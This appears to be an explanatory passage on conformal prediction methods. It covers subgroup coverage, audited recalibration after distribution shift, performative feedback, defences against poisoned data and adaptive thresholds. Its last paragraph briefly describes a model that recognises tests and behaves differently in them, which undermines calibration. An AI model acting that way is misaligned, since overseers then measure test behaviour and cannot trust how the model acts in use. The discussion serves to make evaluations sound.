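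Rare inputs are usually missing from the calibration data. Suppose one patient in a million has a certain combination of age, symptoms and test results. A calibration set of 2,000 patients has a 99.8% chance of containing none of them, so it usually has no information about whether their outcomes are typical or extreme. A method that must cover them in either case needs an interval wide enough for any outcome. This applies to every procedure, so better training cannot avoid it. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes can help, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

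A weaker aim is 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the group is defined. Calibrating at 99.5% achieves this. The misses are then 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one group of that size, they are only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. For groups as small as one patient in a hundred, the level rises to 99.95%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples. A CVaR guarantee requires the same increase in calibration level.

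Naming the groups beforehand makes the guarantee much easier to achieve. If the groups do not overlap, the hospital can compute a separate threshold for each. For overlapping groups, such as patients over 65 and patients of the new clinic, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) learns one number per group and sets the threshold for each case by adding up the numbers for all the groups it belongs to. It fits these numbers by minimising the pinball loss over the calibration set. Groups can also depend on the label, as with patients who turn out to have a rare disease, because the method gives each candidate label its own threshold. The coverage error shrinks at the best possible rate, with the square root of the average number of examples per group, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

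Some group memberships are known only during calibration. A hospital may have recorded the ethnicity of its calibration patients, for example, but be forbidden to use it in a diagnosis. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, treat this as a game. One side chooses the prediction sets C without knowing the group Z, and the other chooses weights f(Z) that expose groups with the wrong coverage:

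min over C of max over f of E[ f(Z) · (M − α) − f(Z)² ]

where M is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. For a group with miss rate m, the best weight is (m − α)/2, which makes its term (m − α)²/4. The chosen sets therefore minimise the average squared error in coverage across groups. This has the same min-max form as robust training, but the maximum is over groups and the quantity is coverage instead of loss. The theory bounds the remaining error but does not guarantee exact coverage for each group.

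### Auditing an old model with a few new labels

Once the clinic is open, the hospital can label a few hundred of the clinic's cases, but retraining a large model on so few may work badly. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old model and trains a second one to predict when the old one is wrong.

1. Split the new labelled cases into two parts.
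2. On the first part, train an audit model to estimate the probability that the old model's top label is correct. It can use the input itself and signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. Correct the old model's probabilities. With two classes, if the old model predicts a tumour and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for a tumour and 0.3 for none.
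4. Calibrate the corrected probabilities on the second part.

Average coverage on the new population is guaranteed even if the audit model is poor, because the second part is fresh data from that population. A good audit model makes the sets larger where the old model is unreliable and smaller elsewhere.

Another version of the method guarantees coverage separately for cases with low and high audit estimates. If the audit model puts some cases in the wrong group, coverage for the truly unreliable cases can fall by up to (1 + α) · e/g, where e is the share of all cases in the wrong group and g is the share that is truly unreliable. With α = 0.1, e = 0.02 and g = 0.2, the loss is at most 11 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee for the truly unreliable cases from 90% to 79%.

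Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a tumour-detection task in which 90% of the images came from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labelled images, every method reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of 90% on images where the old model was unreliable. Retraining produced sets that were too large and hardly distinguished reliable cases from unreliable ones. The audited sets covered the unreliable cases better and were about as small as the ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train on very little data, which the method also has to split.

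A team with no new labels could treat the model's own top labels as correct, but the top label always has the lowest score, so the threshold is too low and each set contains at most one label. In the experiments of Siahkali and colleagues, this gave 29.1% coverage at the highest noise level. Giving random labels to the images about which the model was uncertain raised coverage to 78.4%, with 4.84 labels per set. At the lowest noise level, the same correction gave 90.1% coverage for a target of 80%. The correction does not guarantee that coverage will reach the target.

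### Updates and feedback

Updating the model invalidates the old threshold because the scores now come from a different function. The engineers can compute a new threshold by running the new model on the same calibration cases, provided those cases influenced neither the training nor the choice of the update. If they do this weekly for a year, the counting bound for 52 models raises the sampling allowance for 20,000 examples from 0.010 to 0.014. If they change the training in response to the prediction sets they see, the later models need fresh calibration cases.

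An update can also change the data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies models whose decisions affect the people they later assess. If a team calibrates a new model on data collected while the old one was in use, the total variation distance between the data distributions that the two models produce replaces ρ in the error budget.

In their example, a bank lends to applicants whose credit score is above a cut-off. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of default by λ. Moving the cut-off affects only the applicants between its old and new positions, so the distribution changes by at most λB per unit of movement, where B is the highest density of credit scores. This maximum rate is the sensitivity L, which is 0.5 when λ = 0.2 and B = 2.5.

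The bank wants coverage at equilibrium, where retraining no longer moves the cut-off. As the bank retrains, feedback magnifies errors. An error of size e in one model changes the data, which adds an error of Le to the next model, L²e to the one after, and so on, for a total of e/(1 − L). Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the bank needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback. That is four times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9.

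When L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both coverage and informative sets for every environment with that sensitivity. The proof constructs two environments that look almost the same in any sample. Feedback drives the outcome until it is almost always 1 in the first environment and almost always 0 in the second. The only valid informative set is therefore {1} in the first and {0} in the second, and one cannot tell from the data which to choose. However, L depends on how the distance between models is measured. Doubling all measured distances halves L without changing the environment, so a team can't meaningfully compare its own L with 1 until it has fixed a meaningful scale.

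When the feedback is weaker, Mahrous and Di Pietro repeatedly deploy a model and retrain it on the resulting data. They then deploy an average of the later versions and calibrate it on new data. They tested this on credit scoring, using real applicants' records and simulated attempts to game the model. As the gaming increased, coverage with a threshold from historical data dropped well below 90%, while their method stayed close to 90% with wider intervals. The method requires deploying several interim models, which a bank may accept more readily than a hospital. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses the same problem for losses other than missed labels.

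### Corrupted data

An attacker who can alter r calibration examples can move the threshold by at most r ranks. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If the attacker alters 20 examples, the threshold is no lower than the 880th smallest of the original scores, so average coverage is still at least 88%. Using the 920th smallest score instead restores the guarantee of at least 90%.

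This protects the average, but an attacker may target a single patient. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, therefore certify individual prediction sets. In one test, they divided 1,000 calibration images into 22 parts, built a prediction set from each, and, for 90% coverage, kept only the labels that appeared in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Each corrupt example affects only one part, so a label that appears in all 22 sets is still kept after four corruptions. On CIFAR-10, more than 93% of the final sets were guaranteed to keep all their labels after four corruptions, and the average set contained only 0.94 labels.

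The voting rule treats the 22 sets as independent, although they all concern the same new image and tend to miss the correct label together when the image is hard. Measured coverage was 90.2%, so this dependence did no visible harm in the test.

Corrupt training data are harder to guard against. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and based each label's score on its share of the votes. Each classifier had little data to learn from, and the average prediction set grew to 3.18 labels. Even so, only about 34% of the prediction sets were guaranteed to keep their labels after four corruptions.

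Corrupt training data threatens average coverage less than it threatens individual prediction sets. If the calibration data are clean and separate, it can reduce average coverage only if the attacker knows the calibration examples and can make the model do unusually well on them. A method that trains and calibrates on the same data gives every attacker this opportunity, which is another reason to recalibrate on fresh data after joint training.

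### Adjusting the threshold after every case

If the data keep changing, any fixed threshold eventually goes out of date. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for this situation. It starts at the target error rate α and updates the working rate after each case:

α_(t+1) = α_t + η · (α − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

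The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If the working rate falls to 0 or below, the set contains every label and cannot miss. If it reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss. The rate therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. This limits the sum of the updates, so after T cases the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 0.905/(0.005 · T). That bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chose, and for any sequence of models, so the engineers can retrain at any time.

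But the guarantee applies only to the average over time. A rule that listed every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth would achieve 90% coverage. The method also needs the true label soon after each prediction, and a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result. Because the method adjusts only the threshold and can't improve the model, steadily growing prediction sets are a sign that the model needs retraining.

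### What counts as one task for a language model

Questions from one conversation with a language model share a user and a topic, so they are not separate exchangeable examples, just as several scans of one patient are not. It is safer to treat the whole conversation or task as one example. The calibration set then has to contain many tasks, drawn in the same way as future ones and with outcomes that someone can check. Questions from a public benchmark rarely meet this condition, because they are not sampled from the requests that the model will receive.

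Treating a whole task as one example also helps with systems that make many decisions in a run, each of which could be wrong. Clarke and Stellato work with optimisation software that often finds an excellent solution early and then spends most of its time proving that no better one exists. They train a network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best, check the estimate repeatedly, and stop the software when it falls below a threshold. A run can involve hundreds of these checks, and any of them could stop it too soon. They therefore give each calibration run a single score, the lowest estimate up to the moment when the solution actually became good enough. Setting the threshold lower than about 95% of these scores guards against stopping too soon at any point in the run, with no correction for the number of checks. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the method cut the running time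 of a leading solver by 66% to 95% on five families of problems and by 8% on a sixth.

A language-model agent could use the same construction to decide when its work is ready to submit. The guarantee would cover new tasks from the same source. It would not cover tasks that users invent once they learn what the agent can do, which are another example of feedback from deployment.

The rank argument also requires the system to respond to calibration tasks as it does to real ones. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it, its scores in calibration and in use come from two different functions. Adding calibration tasks would then give a more precise threshold for the model's behaviour in tests rather than in use. Drawing the calibration tasks at random from real use, and having experts judge the results afterwards, would remove the cues that mark a task as a test.
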